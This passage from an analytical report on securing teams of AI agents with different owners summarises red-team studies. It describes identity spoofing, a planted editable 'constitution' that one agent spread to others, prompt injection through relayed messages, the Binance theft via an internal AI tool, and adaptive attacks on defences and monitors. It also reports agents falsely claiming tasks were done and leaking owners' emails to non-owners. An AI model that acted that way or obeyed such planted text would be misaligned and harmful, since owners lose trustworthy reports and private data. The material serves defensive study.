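Models that had refused a request from a user or a document carried it out when another agent relayed it. Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy.

That is plausible, but the evidence is weak. Attacks from a peer succeeded on only one more model than attacks from a user, and on three more than attacks from a document. If the source made no difference and three models happened to respond inconsistently, all three would favour the peer one time in eight. Nearly every model failed every test, so attacks from a peer had little room to succeed more often. The models also date from July 2025. The study is better evidence that agents of that time were easy to attack by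 any route than that peers are especially persuasive.

When agents obey each other, an attack on one can spread to many others. The survey describes an experiment in which a single manipulated image, given to one agent, compromised more than a million others as agents relayed it. It also describes experiments in which attackers hid instructions in the reasoning that agents pass to each other, or in fields of structured data. None of these attackers needed access to the channels between the agents.

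How far an attack spreads depends partly on which agents read which others' messages. Suppose one agent in a team of ten is compromised, and its message has a single 30% chance of persuading each agent that reads it. Each agent it persuades is then compromised too and passes the message on in the same way.

| Arrangement | Other agents compromised, on average |
|---|---|
| A chain, where each agent reads only the one before it and the first is compromised | 0.4 |
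| A lead that exchanges messages with nine helpers, one of which is compromised | 1.0 |
| A shared channel, where everyone reads everything | 8.1 |

These figures are calculated from the assumed 30%, not measured. With a lead, the attack has to compromise the lead before it can reach the other eight helpers, so the average number of compromised agents is 0.3 + 8 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 1.02. In the channel, the first message compromises 2.7 agents on average, and each of those can then try to persuade the rest.

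The safety of the arrangement with a lead depends on how carefully the helpers check the lead's instructions. If they obey without checking, as in the teams the survey describes, the average rises from 1.0 to 2.7. If the attacker compromises the lead first, all nine helpers follow.

The hospital could slow an attack by showing each agent only the messages it needs. But agents would then receive less of the information that only one colleague has, and groups of agents already share such information poorly.

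### Six agents and twenty researchers

*Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, is the most detailed account of attacks on agents that share a channel with people. In February 2026, the researchers set up six agents on Discord, a chat platform, and invited others to break them. Twenty AI researchers took part over two weeks.

The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to chat, memory and tools. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn used the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, and Doug and Mira used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine, 20 gigabytes of storage, an unrestricted command line and email. It could also edit every file in its workspace, including its own instructions. Each agent had an owner with administrative control, and everyone else counted as a non-owner.

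This set-up was permissive. The researchers deliberately went against OpenClaw's security advice that its agents aren't meant for several users. They were also looking for examples and didn't count how often attacks worked, so their sixteen cases show what can go wrong but not how likely it is.

One researcher tried to pass as Ash's owner, Chris, by changing a display name. In their existing channel, Ash checked the account number behind the name and refused. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same name. Ash had no record there of its earlier suspicion and accepted the name. It followed instructions to delete its memory and configuration files and to give the impostor administrator access. The account number was available both times, so the second attempt would also have failed if ordinary software had checked the number before any message reached the model.

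The agents also did most of what non-owners asked, as long as it didn't look harmful. A researcher who blamed Ash for a lost email and claimed to be short of time got a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to that researcher, and then the full text of nine. Another, upset that Ash had named people in a public post, rejected every remedy as insufficient. Ash eventually deleted names from its memory and agreed to leave the server, but refused to erase its entire memory file. Chris ended the dispute with one message reminding Ash whose server it was.

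Jarvis reacted to the wording of requests rather than to what information would leave the mailbox. It refused when a non-owner asked for a Social Security number that the researchers had planted in its owner's email. When the same non-owner asked for the emails themselves, Jarvis returned them, including that number, a bank account number and medical details.

Several times, agents reported work as finished when it wasn't. A non-owner asked Ash to delete an email containing a secret, but Ash had no tool for deleting emails. With the non-owner's approval, it reset its email program instead, which cut it off from its mailbox, and then reported that the secret was gone. Chris found the email still on the provider's website. On another occasion, Ash announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but kept responding. False reports like these do more harm in a team than in a private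 chat, because colleagues rely on them. If the contractor's agent falsely reports that it has deleted a forged certificate, nobody will look for the remaining copy.

Some attacks only used up resources. The mail server of Doug and Mira's owner stopped working after about ten emails with large attachments. A non-owner also got Ash and Flux to answer each other's messages for about an hour.

In the clearest case of an attack that spread, a researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the server and to keep a link to it in its memory. The document was on an outside website where the researcher could edit it, and the researcher later added "holidays" on which agents had to behave in particular ways. Ash refused to follow these about half the time, but the researcher reworded the entries, sometimes using Ash's reasons for refusing, until Ash complied in every case. It sent emails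 meant to make Flux shut down, and it removed people from the server because a planted list named them as banned. Without being told to, it also gave other agents the link and explained the document to them.

Doug taught Mira how to download research papers, and they worked out together why the first method failed on Mira's machine. This exchange was harmless, but attacks spread through the same habit of passing on useful instructions, so a team can't simply train the habit away.

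Other attacks failed. One agent refused to broadcast a fake system update containing hidden instructions. It also resisted instructions inside an image, fake configuration commands and more than 14 variations on tags that claimed special authority. Ash wouldn't forge the sender of an email. Jarvis wouldn't bypass the mail program to alter stored emails, although it was technically able to. Doug noticed that a researcher was making the same suspicious requests to it and to Mira. It warned Mira, which announced that it would stop complying. The researchers found no lasting note of this decision in Mira's memory files, so Mira may not have kept to it.

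Doug and Mira also turned away a researcher who emailed them claiming to be their real owner and said that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. They were right to refuse, but they checked the claim by asking the owner's Discord account, which the impostor would have controlled if the email had been true. They then treated each other's agreement as further confirmation.

Most of the failed attacks were recognizable as attacks because they contained odd codes, claims of special powers or openly dishonest requests. The successful ones looked like a colleague asking for help, which is a problem for mixed teams because nearly every message in them looks like that. Ash appears in most of the serious failures, but the researchers also seem to have attacked it most, so the study doesn't establish which of the two models is safer.

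### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and one of the tools they used on the way was an AI system belonging to Binance itself. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, gives the sequence from the company's own report:

- In June, an engineer on the team that manages Binance's wallets downloaded a tampered developer tool. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned who else worked on the wallets.
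- In September, they approached a second engineer with a fake job offer. The interviews ended with a coding test that contained malware.
- On 20 October, they used this engineer's computer and an internal AI tool to gain control of systems belonging to two wallet developers.
- On 29 October, they ran a malicious script with stolen credentials against the service that signs payments. Within four minutes, they had emptied five wallets of one currency and were moving on to others.

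The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it.

People disagreed about how much AI had to do with the Binance theft. *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft* (Sinkewicz, 2026), published the day after the theft and before Binance had published anything about the method, quoted Eric Schiffer, who saw it as the start of a wave of AI hacking. *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened* (Landymore, 2026) focused on the first step and attributed the hack to employees "vibe coding" (letting AI write their programs). The engineer had been trying to install an AI coding tool in June, but the malware was in Homebrew, a common program for installing software, and somebody looking for a text editor could have clicked on the same malicious advertisement.

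Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, took a narrower view in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. Poisoned software, a fake recruiter, reused credentials and an overly broad permission are all old methods, and in Segal's words, "None of it required a model." Only the use of the victim's AI tool was new. (Cybore sells software that detects suspicious activity in video calls, but this argument doesn't obviously help it.)

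Segal's reading fits the dates best. The AI tool helped the attackers get from one engineer's computer to two others nine days before the theft, and the theft itself used stolen credentials. The case also isn't evidence of prompt injection, because an attacker who controls an engineer's computer can give the engineer's AI tool orders directly, and no filter for hidden instructions would flag them. A tool that couldn't reach other people's machines on one engineer's orders alone would have been better protection. According to Slashdot's *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews, AI Tool* (2026), Binance has since rebuilt both the tool and the wallet system and is bringing in an independent expert to review its work.

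### Keeping instructions apart from data

The most ambitious defence accepts that a model may fall for planted text and builds the rest of the system so that this matters less. CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, divides the work between two models and an ordinary program:

1. A planning model sees only the user's request and writes the steps as a short program. It never sees the documents.
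2. A reading model extracts facts from the documents. It has no tools, so a hidden instruction can't make it do anything except return a wrong fact.
3. An interpreter runs the program. It labels every value with its source and checks the labels against fixed rules before it uses a tool.

Suppose the buyer asks the hospital's agent to pay the supplier if the certificate is valid. The plan is to read the certificate number, look it up with the issuing body and, if it is valid, pay the account on file. Hidden text in the certificate can't add a step to this plan. If the text contains an account number, the interpreter can detect that the number came from the certificate and block any payment to it.

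Hyland-Wood and colleagues report that CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo with provable security, compared with 84% for an agent without defences. AgentDojo is a test set of everyday jobs for agents, such as handling emails and bank transfers. The loss is about one in twelve of the tasks the undefended agent could do, which seems acceptable for anything involving money. The design is poorly suited to tasks such as "do whatever the supplier's email asks", because the steps have to come from the untrusted text.

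CaMeL protects the plan but doesn't guarantee that the information the plan uses is true. If the plan had relied on the reading model's opinion of whether the certificate looked valid, one hidden sentence could have changed the answer from no to yes. The lookup with the issuing body prevents this, but someone has to think of including it. Someone also has to specify whose requests CaMeL should trust. In a channel shared by two firms, a request from the supplier's manager could produce a protected plan that serves the wrong firm.

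### Avoiding dangerous combinations

A simpler approach is to look at what an agent can do in total. The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that has private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside. Any two of these are manageable, but with all three, an attacker can make the agent send the data out. According to Hyland-Wood and colleagues, Meta's Agents Rule of Two widens the third item to include any action that changes something, and allows an agent at most two of the three in one session unless a person supervises it.

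The buyer's agent breaks this rule because it reads contracts, receives messages from other firms and makes payments. The hospital could divide the job so that one agent reads outside messages and another makes payments. But if the first agent forwards what it has read, the second is also reading untrusted content. To apply the rule, the hospital therefore has to trace outside text through the whole team.

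The first agent could instead send only a form whose fields accept nothing but a date or a yes or no. Such fields have no room for an instruction, though a date can still be wrong. Adding a comments box would remove this protection, because the survey found that attackers can put instructions in the text fields of structured data. The form would also leave out useful information that nobody had planned for. For example, it would have no field for reporting that the lift at the loading bay is broken, so a person would have to read that message.

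### Isolation, monitoring and quarantine

Isolation limits what an attacker can reach from a compromised agent. Segal recommends running unfamiliar code only on a disposable virtual machine. If the Binance engineer had run the coding test on one, that would have "removed the entire attack".

Each agent in *Agents of Chaos* had a separate machine, which kept the damage away from the researchers' own computers. The constitution still spread because the agents could share the link in chat, and agents on separate machines can mislead each other if they can communicate.

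Monitoring means having a person, a program or another model watch for suspicious messages and actions. Hyland-Wood and colleagues describe experiments by Greenblatt and others in which a weaker but trusted model checked code written by a stronger one that was trying to plant flaws. The checks made hidden flaws much less likely to get through, but some still did.

False alarms are the main drawback of monitoring. Suppose the hospital's channel carries 2,000 messages a week and two of them are malicious. A monitor that catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary messages will raise about 22 alarms a week, of which about 20 are false. Staff who investigate 20 harmless messages a week will probably grow careless with the two malicious ones. Monitoring only payments and changes to stored account numbers would produce far fewer alarms.

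After detecting an attack, the hospital has to quarantine the compromised agent by stopping it, blocking its keys and holding back any messages and payments it has queued. Then the hospital has to find out who read the agent's earlier messages and what they saved. Restarting the agent isn't enough if its memory still contains the poisoned note, as Ash's memory contained the link. The hospital has to restore a copy of the memory from before the attack, which loses whatever the agent has legitimately learned since.

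Even a quick quarantine can fall short, as Binance's did in June, because the attackers keep whatever information they have already obtained. Quarantine also depends on people reporting incidents. Segal points out that an employee who ran malware during a secret job interview has a personal reason to keep quiet, and recommends that companies promise in advance not to punish anyone for reporting it.

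An attacker can also turn quarantine against the team. Ash removed innocent people because of a planted list, and its emails to Flux were an attempt to shut down a healthy agent. If any agent could suspend another by raising an alarm, a forger could suspend the one agent that checks certificates properly. Instead, an alarm could automatically pause payments, while a person decides who stays out of the channel.

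### When attackers adapt

Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite work by Nasr and others, who got past 12 recent defences against prompt injection and similar attacks, most of them more than 90% of the time. Most of these defences were originally reported to stop almost all attacks. Developers usually test a defence against a fixed set of known attacks, but a real attacker sees what fails and tries something else, as the researcher with the constitution did.

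Even without learning anything, an attacker gains from repetition. If a filter stops 90% of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of n gets through is

1 − 0.9ⁿ.

If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, an attacker has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts and over 90% in 22. An attacker who learns from each refusal needs fewer attempts. Blocking a sender after the first few attempts helps, unless the attacker can try again through another teammate.

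Training a model to recognise attacks, filtering its input and monitoring its output all share this weakness, because they depend on telling a bad message from a good one. They are still worth having because they stop careless attackers and make the others work harder. Limits that apply whatever the agent believes hold up better. If the payment system accepts only confirmed accounts, a more convincing message to the buyer's agent doesn't help the forger get paid. Such limits can have bugs, and they don't cover a false statement inside a permitted action, such as a wrong delivery date.

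A forger who can't get past the payment system will probably target whoever can change its list of accounts. In the Binance case, the attackers spent part of the autumn interviewing an engineer for a fake job. The hospital's finance office should expect a phone call about the supplier's new bank details and verify it by calling the supplier on the number in the signed contract.

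## Commitments, reputations and shared records

A phone call to the supplier can confirm a bank account, but neither the call nor a valid signature can establish that the supplier will deliver once the hospital has paid. Firms that deal with strangers therefore rely on arrangements outside the two parties, such as a reputation or deposit that a cheat would lose. AI agents can do the same, but most of these arrangements need a record of who did what that both sides accept.

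### When cheating pays

Suppose the hospital and the supplier trade every month. The hospital cooperates by paying on time, and the supplier by shipping good parts. Either can cheat instead. If both cooperate, each earns R = 3. If both cheat, each earns P = 1. If only one cheats, it earns T = 5 and its partner earns nothing. Each month is therefore a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party earns more by cheating, whatever the other does. Over many months, though, a party that cheats may lose more in later trade than it gained by cheating.

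Let d be the weight of next month's earnings relative to this month's, and q the chance that a defection stays attached to the party that cheated. If it does, that party earns only 1 a month from then on. If it doesn't, the cheat comes back as a newcomer, and everyone cooperates with newcomers. Cooperating forever is worth R/(1 − d), and cheating once is worth

T + d[qP + (1 − q)R]/(1 − d).

Cooperation therefore holds when

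T − R ≤ dq(R − P)/(1 − d).

The left side is the immediate gain from cheating, and the right side is the expected loss of later trade. With d = 0.6, the condition becomes 2 ≤ 3q, so q must be at least 2/3. Cooperating is worth 7.5, while cheating once is worth 6.5 if the record always follows the cheat and 9.5 if it never does.

A defection damages the culprit's reputation only if other firms hear of it, can prove it and can still recognise the culprit. If they hear of 90% of defections and can prove 80% of those, they must still recognise the culprit in about 93% of the proven cases to bring q up to 2/3. Even a perfect shared record doesn't deter defection when d is below 0.5, for example because the supplier is about to leave the market.

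### Reputations that agents can abandon

Dropping a bad record and starting again under a new name is called whitewashing. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) explains the usual defence, which is to distrust newcomers until they have "paid their dues". Suppose every newcomer in the example above earns only 1 a month for the first three months. Cheating is then no longer worthwhile, even if nobody can ever trace a cheat, because the cheat gains 2 but loses 2.35 in today's value over the next three months. But the rule also harms honest newcomers, who each lose just over half the value of their future trade.

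A reputation system collects ratings from many parties, unlike the private estimates that one agent keeps about its teammates. It is therefore open to fake ratings as well as fresh starts. Someone who creates many identities to gain influence is carrying out a Sybil attack. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, measured how common this is on ERC-8004, a public registry where anyone can list an agent and rate other people's. It went live in January 2026 and runs on several blockchains, which are shared ledgers that no single company controls. By 13 May, it had more than 170,000 agents and 150,000 ratings on the three blockchains they studied:

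| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents with a valid description and a working address | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Median cost of posting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated fake identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing those reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The registry doesn't let owners rate their own agents, but an owner can get around this rule by opening another account. The ratings also measure different things, such as uptime or success rate, so averaging them makes little sense. Some of the flagged reviewers may be genuine, since the flags depend on patterns of behaviour, but the prices are harder to dismiss. At these rates, a thousand good reviews cost at most $55.

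One remedy is to count only ratings that trace back to someone the buyer already trusts. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues at Circle Research, 2026) treats past payments as a network and rates a seller by the paths that connect it to the buyer's trusted contacts. However many fake customers an attacker creates, they add little unless real money links them to those contacts. In simulated attacks on 813 buyers, manipulating the ratings cost 20% of the buyers' total spending, which made it about 23 times harder than manipulating a standard method that recommends sellers used by similar buyers. A new firm with no such links still faces the newcomer's problem.

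Even an honest reputation can attract cheating. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, point out that a better reputation brings in more business, which means more future income but also more money to steal at once. In the simplest case of their model, where reputations change very slowly and nobody pays a deposit, a better reputation makes cheating more tempting when

θ > f/(1 − β).

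Here θ is the share of the money an agent handles that it could steal, f is its fee as a share of that money, and β is the weight of the next period's income. Suppose θ is 70% and f is 6%. If β = 0.9, the agent's present and future fees are worth 60% of one period's turnover, which is less than it could steal, so temptation grows with reputation. If β = 0.95, they are worth 120%, which is more than it could steal, so a good reputation makes the agent more careful.

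Gatta and colleagues also find that a single bad rating on a long record usually deters less than having to start from nothing, because the rest of the record keeps attracting customers. A hospital that relies on scores should therefore also limit how much it entrusts to any one agent. *AgentValve* (2026) makes the same point about ERC-8004, where a score does not limit how much a buyer can lose.

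An agent can also keep a reputation score that it earned with different code. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) notes that classical reputation methods weren't designed for agents whose owners replace their code.

### Deposits, contracts and conditional programs

A commitment device makes breaking a promise costly or impossible. The simplest is a deposit. If the supplier leaves an amount S with a neutral party and loses it whenever someone proves a breach, which happens with chance r, the condition for cooperation becomes

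T − R ≤ dq(R − P)/(1 − d) + rS.

A deposit works even if the cheat disappears, because the money stays behind. With q = 0 and r = 0.8, a deposit of 2.5 is enough. But it ties up money that an honest supplier could use elsewhere. Gatta and colleagues warn that a larger deposit could defeat its own purpose if tying up the money costs the supplier more than the fee it earns, because honest work would then be unprofitable.

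Contracts let the parties set penalties in advance and leave the judgement to a court or arbitrator. In an escrow arrangement, the hospital pays a third party, which releases the money once an evaluator confirms the work. This protects both sides from each other but not from a dishonest evaluator. The evidence so far favours such arrangements. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite *CoopEval*, a comparison of four mechanisms among language-model agents, in which contracts and mediation produced far more cooperation than repeated interaction or reputation. They also describe a simulated market of 18 agents in which a mediator who guaranteed both sides of each trade did better than costly punishments or a court with a public ledger.

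Software agents can also let each other read their code, an option that people lack. Moshe Tennenholtz analysed this in 2004 under the name "program equilibrium". Suppose both parties to the monthly trade submit a program with the rule "cooperate if the other program is an exact copy of this one, otherwise cheat". The two copies cooperate and earn 3 each. A party that submits anything else faces a program that cheats, so it earns at most 1, and neither side gains by changing its program. Because one extra space in the code would stop the programs from matching, later researchers designed programs that cooperate if they can prove that the other will.

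Nobody can give such a proof for a large language model, and firms keep their agents' instructions secret anyway. They can instead put the promise into a short program, often called a smart contract, that both sides can read and neither can change alone. The hospital's contract could release the payment when the issuing body confirms the certificate and the ward signs for the scanners. The agents' reasoning can then stay private, because it doesn't affect the payment.

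### Threats, rigid promises and mistakes

A device that makes promises believable also makes threats believable. Suppose a week's delay would cost the hospital €100,000, and the supplier's agent binds itself to cancel the delivery unless the hospital pays €20,000 extra. The hospital does better by paying. If the hospital's agent had already bound itself never to pay more than the agreed price, the supplier would have had no reason to make the threat. Each side therefore gains by committing first, but if both commit before hearing from the other, the supplier's agent cancels the delivery, which neither side wanted. The hospital can reduce this danger by letting its agent make only certain kinds of commitment without approval, such as a deposit up to a fixed sum, and requiring a person to approve any that threaten the other side.

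Programs also enforce their terms exactly as written. If a program releases payment when the ward signs for a crate, the money has gone even if the crate turns out to hold the wrong scanners. The program can't take into account what the parties meant, as a court could.

Mistakes also become harder to undo. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, give the example of a buyer who mistakenly authorises an agent to spend $20,000 on servers instead of $10,000. The buyer corrects the limit while the agent is still negotiating, but the agent checked its limit only at the start. It agrees to a price above the new limit, and the buyer has to go through the marketplace's dispute process. Reid and colleagues suggest that both agents first restate the terms in a fixed format, and that deals take effect only after a cooling-off period. The cooling-off period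 helps with errors, but the other side can't count on the deal until it ends. A day's wait might suit a server purchase, but it would be too long for a crew that has to leave the same afternoon.

### Prevention and punishment in a simulated town

In November 2026, Hyland-Wood and colleagues tested whether blocking harmful actions or punishing them works better. They ran four studies with 79 runs in all, and registered their hypotheses before each study. They rebuilt Emergence World, a simulated town where agents talk, work and vote but can also punch, intimidate, steal and set fire to buildings. In the original, a population running on a Grok model lost all ten of its members within four days. The new version also had ten agents, all running on one newer Grok model, and each run covered two or three simulated days.

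The researchers' own system, CoordX, records each action as a signed entry in a shared record. It can also apply a rule that refuses certain entries, which prevents the action. The first study compared seven settings with three runs each. Runs without any controls averaged 12.3 crimes. Runs that signed every action but enforced nothing averaged 8.7, which the researchers don't consider a meaningful difference given how much the runs varied. With the rule in force, there were no crimes, and the system refused 87 attempts. One of the three towns still collapsed, because its agents ran out of energy.

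Other settings allowed a limited number of each crime. The limits held, but in one run the agents used up their allowance of intimidation and moved on to punching. Banning one harmful action may lead agents to another that nobody thought to ban.

The second study added punishment. A victim or witness could report a crime, and the culprit paid a penalty if the report was proven. In one version, the shared record supplied the proof. In the other, proof depended on witnesses, which the researchers simulated by giving each report a fixed chance of success based on Australian police statistics (48.6% for intimidation, for example). Agents first had to walk to the police station to report anything, and few did. The third study let them report from anywhere:

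| Total crimes in five runs | Reports at the police station (three days) | Reports from anywhere (two days) |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | 191 | Not tested |
| Punishment, proof by witnesses | 267 | 154 |
| Punishment, proof by signed record | 260 | 118 |
| Refusal of criminal actions | 0 | Not tested |

When agents could report from anywhere, the signed record proved 92% of reports and witnesses proved 42%. This gap mostly reflects the design, since the researchers set the witnesses' chances and the record always proved a report that matched a real crime. A more informative result is that agents committed fewer crimes with the signed record in four of the five pairs of runs. But the agents in that version also knew from their instructions that a reported crime was always proven, and being told this may have influenced them more than the proof itself.

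Punishment had no visible effect on Anchor, the agent that committed 86% of the crimes in the third study and received 54 of the 57 penalties. Anchor's profile included the instruction to "manufacture productive conflict". The median time between a penalty and the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour. Culprits in that study also made 32 attacks on agents that had reported them.

The penalties may have been too small. A typical crime gained the culprit 80 points of influence, which raised its pay, and a proven report took away 210. Since agents reported only about a third of crimes, the expected penalty was about 69 points with the signed record and 34 with witnesses, both less than the gain. With certain proof, a reporting rate of 38% would have cancelled the gain. Anchor probably wouldn't have cared, since in its reasoning it treated a report as more of the conflict it was supposed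 to create. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite another simulation in which harsher punishments did reduce crime, so these results don't show that agents in general ignore penalties.

### A host that cheats

In the first three studies, one honest program checked every action, and an ordinary central log would have worked just as well. The fourth study divided the ten agents among three organisations. In some runs, one organisation hosted the platform, including the only log. In others, each organisation checked every entry itself. In these runs, an action went ahead only if both other organisations accepted it. An accused agent's organisation had no say in whether the complaint was proven.

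The researchers also programmed the host's organisation to cheat. It tried to let its own agents commit crimes, erase those crimes from its log and file false complaints against the others. The results are totals from five runs each:

| | Crimes | False complaints proven |
|---|---|---|
| Central host, honest | 0 | None filed |
| Central host, cheating | 71 | 55 of 55 |
| Shared record, everyone honest | 0 | None filed |
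| Shared record, one organisation cheating | 0 | 0 of 55 |

The cheating host also rejected all 42 complaints about real crimes. The agents did little to protect themselves. Agents from the honest organisations filed more complaints on the second day than on the first, even though none had succeeded, and no agent proposed expelling a member of the cheating organisation.

The figures in the table follow from the rules, so the researchers expected them. They confirm that the system worked against these particular cheats. But requiring everyone else's consent also gives each organisation a veto. A dishonest organisation could use it to block honest actions or genuine complaints, which the study didn't test.

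The study has other limits. All the agents ran on one model, and one agent with an unusual profile committed most of the crimes. The researchers ran each setting three to five times and did no significance tests. The agents could not attack CoordX itself. Two of the three authors designed its protocol and all three designed its rule system, though they published every run and their code. The rules also can't judge what a message means, so agents could still lie to each other.

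The most useful finding for the hospital is that a signed record has no effect until somebody uses it to refuse an action or settle a complaint. The hospital should block breaches that software can recognise in advance, such as a payment to an unconfirmed account. It can penalise other breaches, such as late deliveries. If the supplier runs the shared platform, the hospital should keep its own copy of the record.

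### What a log has to contain

Suppose the hospital paid the supplier €40,000 because the contractor's agent had reported an expired safety certificate as valid. To find out why, investigators need more than the messages in the channel:

| What to record | In this case | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| The request and who made it | The buyer asked for payment "once the certificate is in order" | Whether a person asked for a shortcut |
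| The copy of the agent, its model version and its instructions | The contractor's second copy, updated on Monday | Whether a change caused the error |
| What the agent read, with a fingerprint of each file | A certificate with the expiry date on page two | Whether the right information was available |
| What it concluded and passed on | "Valid", with no date | Where the error entered the chain |
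| The authority used and any approval | A grant of up to €50,000, with no approval by a person | Who allowed the payment |

Reid and colleagues recommend logging what an agent inferred as well as what it received, because agents sometimes fill gaps with invented facts. They add that an agent's written reasoning is a useful clue to why it acted but doesn't prove it, because the reasoning doesn't always match what determined the action.

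In a team with several owners, each firm usually keeps its own log, and the logs may not fit together. Reid and colleagues suggest a common way of identifying agents, a shared log that nobody can secretly alter, and a signature from each firm on its own agents' entries. One common way to reveal alterations is to give each entry a hash that also depends on the previous one:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ).

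If the contractor later changes entry 7, every hash from h₇ onwards changes. The hospital will notice if it has kept a copy of h₁₀. It won't notice an entry that was false from the start, though the signature still shows who made it.

A shared log can also expose salaries, patient details or prices, since every firm holds a copy. The firms could share only the hashes, keep the full entries themselves and hand those over if there is a dispute. They would also have to agree how long to keep the entries, because a hash can't replace an entry that its owner has deleted.

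### User, operator and developer

Investigators may be unable to identify a single culprit even from a complete log. Reid and colleagues distinguish three kinds of failure. In the first, nobody can trace the cause because records are missing. In the second, the records are complete but the decisive step is hard to find. In the third, no decisive step exists because several reasonable actions combined badly. They recommend naming an accountable person for each agent in advance, so that responsibility doesn't depend on finding the cause afterwards.

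Since an agent has nothing to lose, responsibility falls on the people and firms that controlled different parts of what happened:

- The user is responsible for the request. If the buyer had told the agent not to wait for the certificate, the fault would lie mainly with the buyer.
- The operator configures the agent and decides what it can access. If the contractor had set its agent to read only the first page to save money, the contractor would be the obvious party to blame. But the hospital is also an operator, and it let its own agent pay out on a single message.
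- The developer trains the model. If an update made the model misread clearly printed dates, and the developer knew but told no one, much of the responsibility would be the developer's.

These are reasons for assigning blame, but the law may divide the cost differently depending on the country, the contracts and the type of damage. Operators shouldn't expect to avoid liability by blaming the software. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about a discount, although the airline had in effect argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. That case involved one company and one customer, and a dispute among several firms' agents would be harder to settle. The hospital, the supplier and the contractor can reduce the uncertainty by agreeing beforehand who pays for which kinds of failure.

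### Guidance for agents with different owners

The report by Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute is the most detailed government-commissioned guidance of 2026 on this situation. It was written for Australia's industry department and came out in August. It offers options for different levels of risk and doesn't commit the Australian government to any policy. For controls on individual agents, it refers readers to Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* and to *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, from Australia's cyber agency and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance.

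Reid and colleagues first ask organisations to work out who governs the agents involved. One organisation may govern them all, several may have agreed on common rules, or there may be no common authority. An organisation can move between these situations without noticing. For example, a service built for human customers starts dealing with other people's agents as soon as a customer sends one.

The hospital's channel needs common rules, and the guidance suggests first agreeing on what words mean. In one example, two agents exchange an order for 18 units of coffee to arrive on 03-07-2026. The buyer's agent means 18 bags on 7 March, but the supplier's understands 18 crates on 3 July. A fixed format doesn't prevent this, because each firm reads the fields differently. The guidance also suggests that the firms agree on standards of conduct, a procedure for disputes and a joint plan for responding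 to data leaks. It suggests that a person approve consequential actions. The firms should also test their agents together, since no firm can see how the others' agents work.

Where no common rules exist, organisations should assume that any agent they meet may be hostile, however cooperative it seems. They can give their own agent a narrow task and few tools, or deal only with agents that use shared identity and reputation services. The second option is hard to use for now because, according to Reid and colleagues, no reputation system in use both withstands fake identities and corrects for language models' tendency to give praise more weight than criticism when combining reports.

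Much of this guidance is ahead of practice. Few of the companies consulted for it in mid-2026 were deliberately connecting agents with each other, even internally. The hospital and its two partners would have to write most of their rules themselves. They could begin by agreeing whether "delivered" means the scanners are in the loading bay or the scanners are working.
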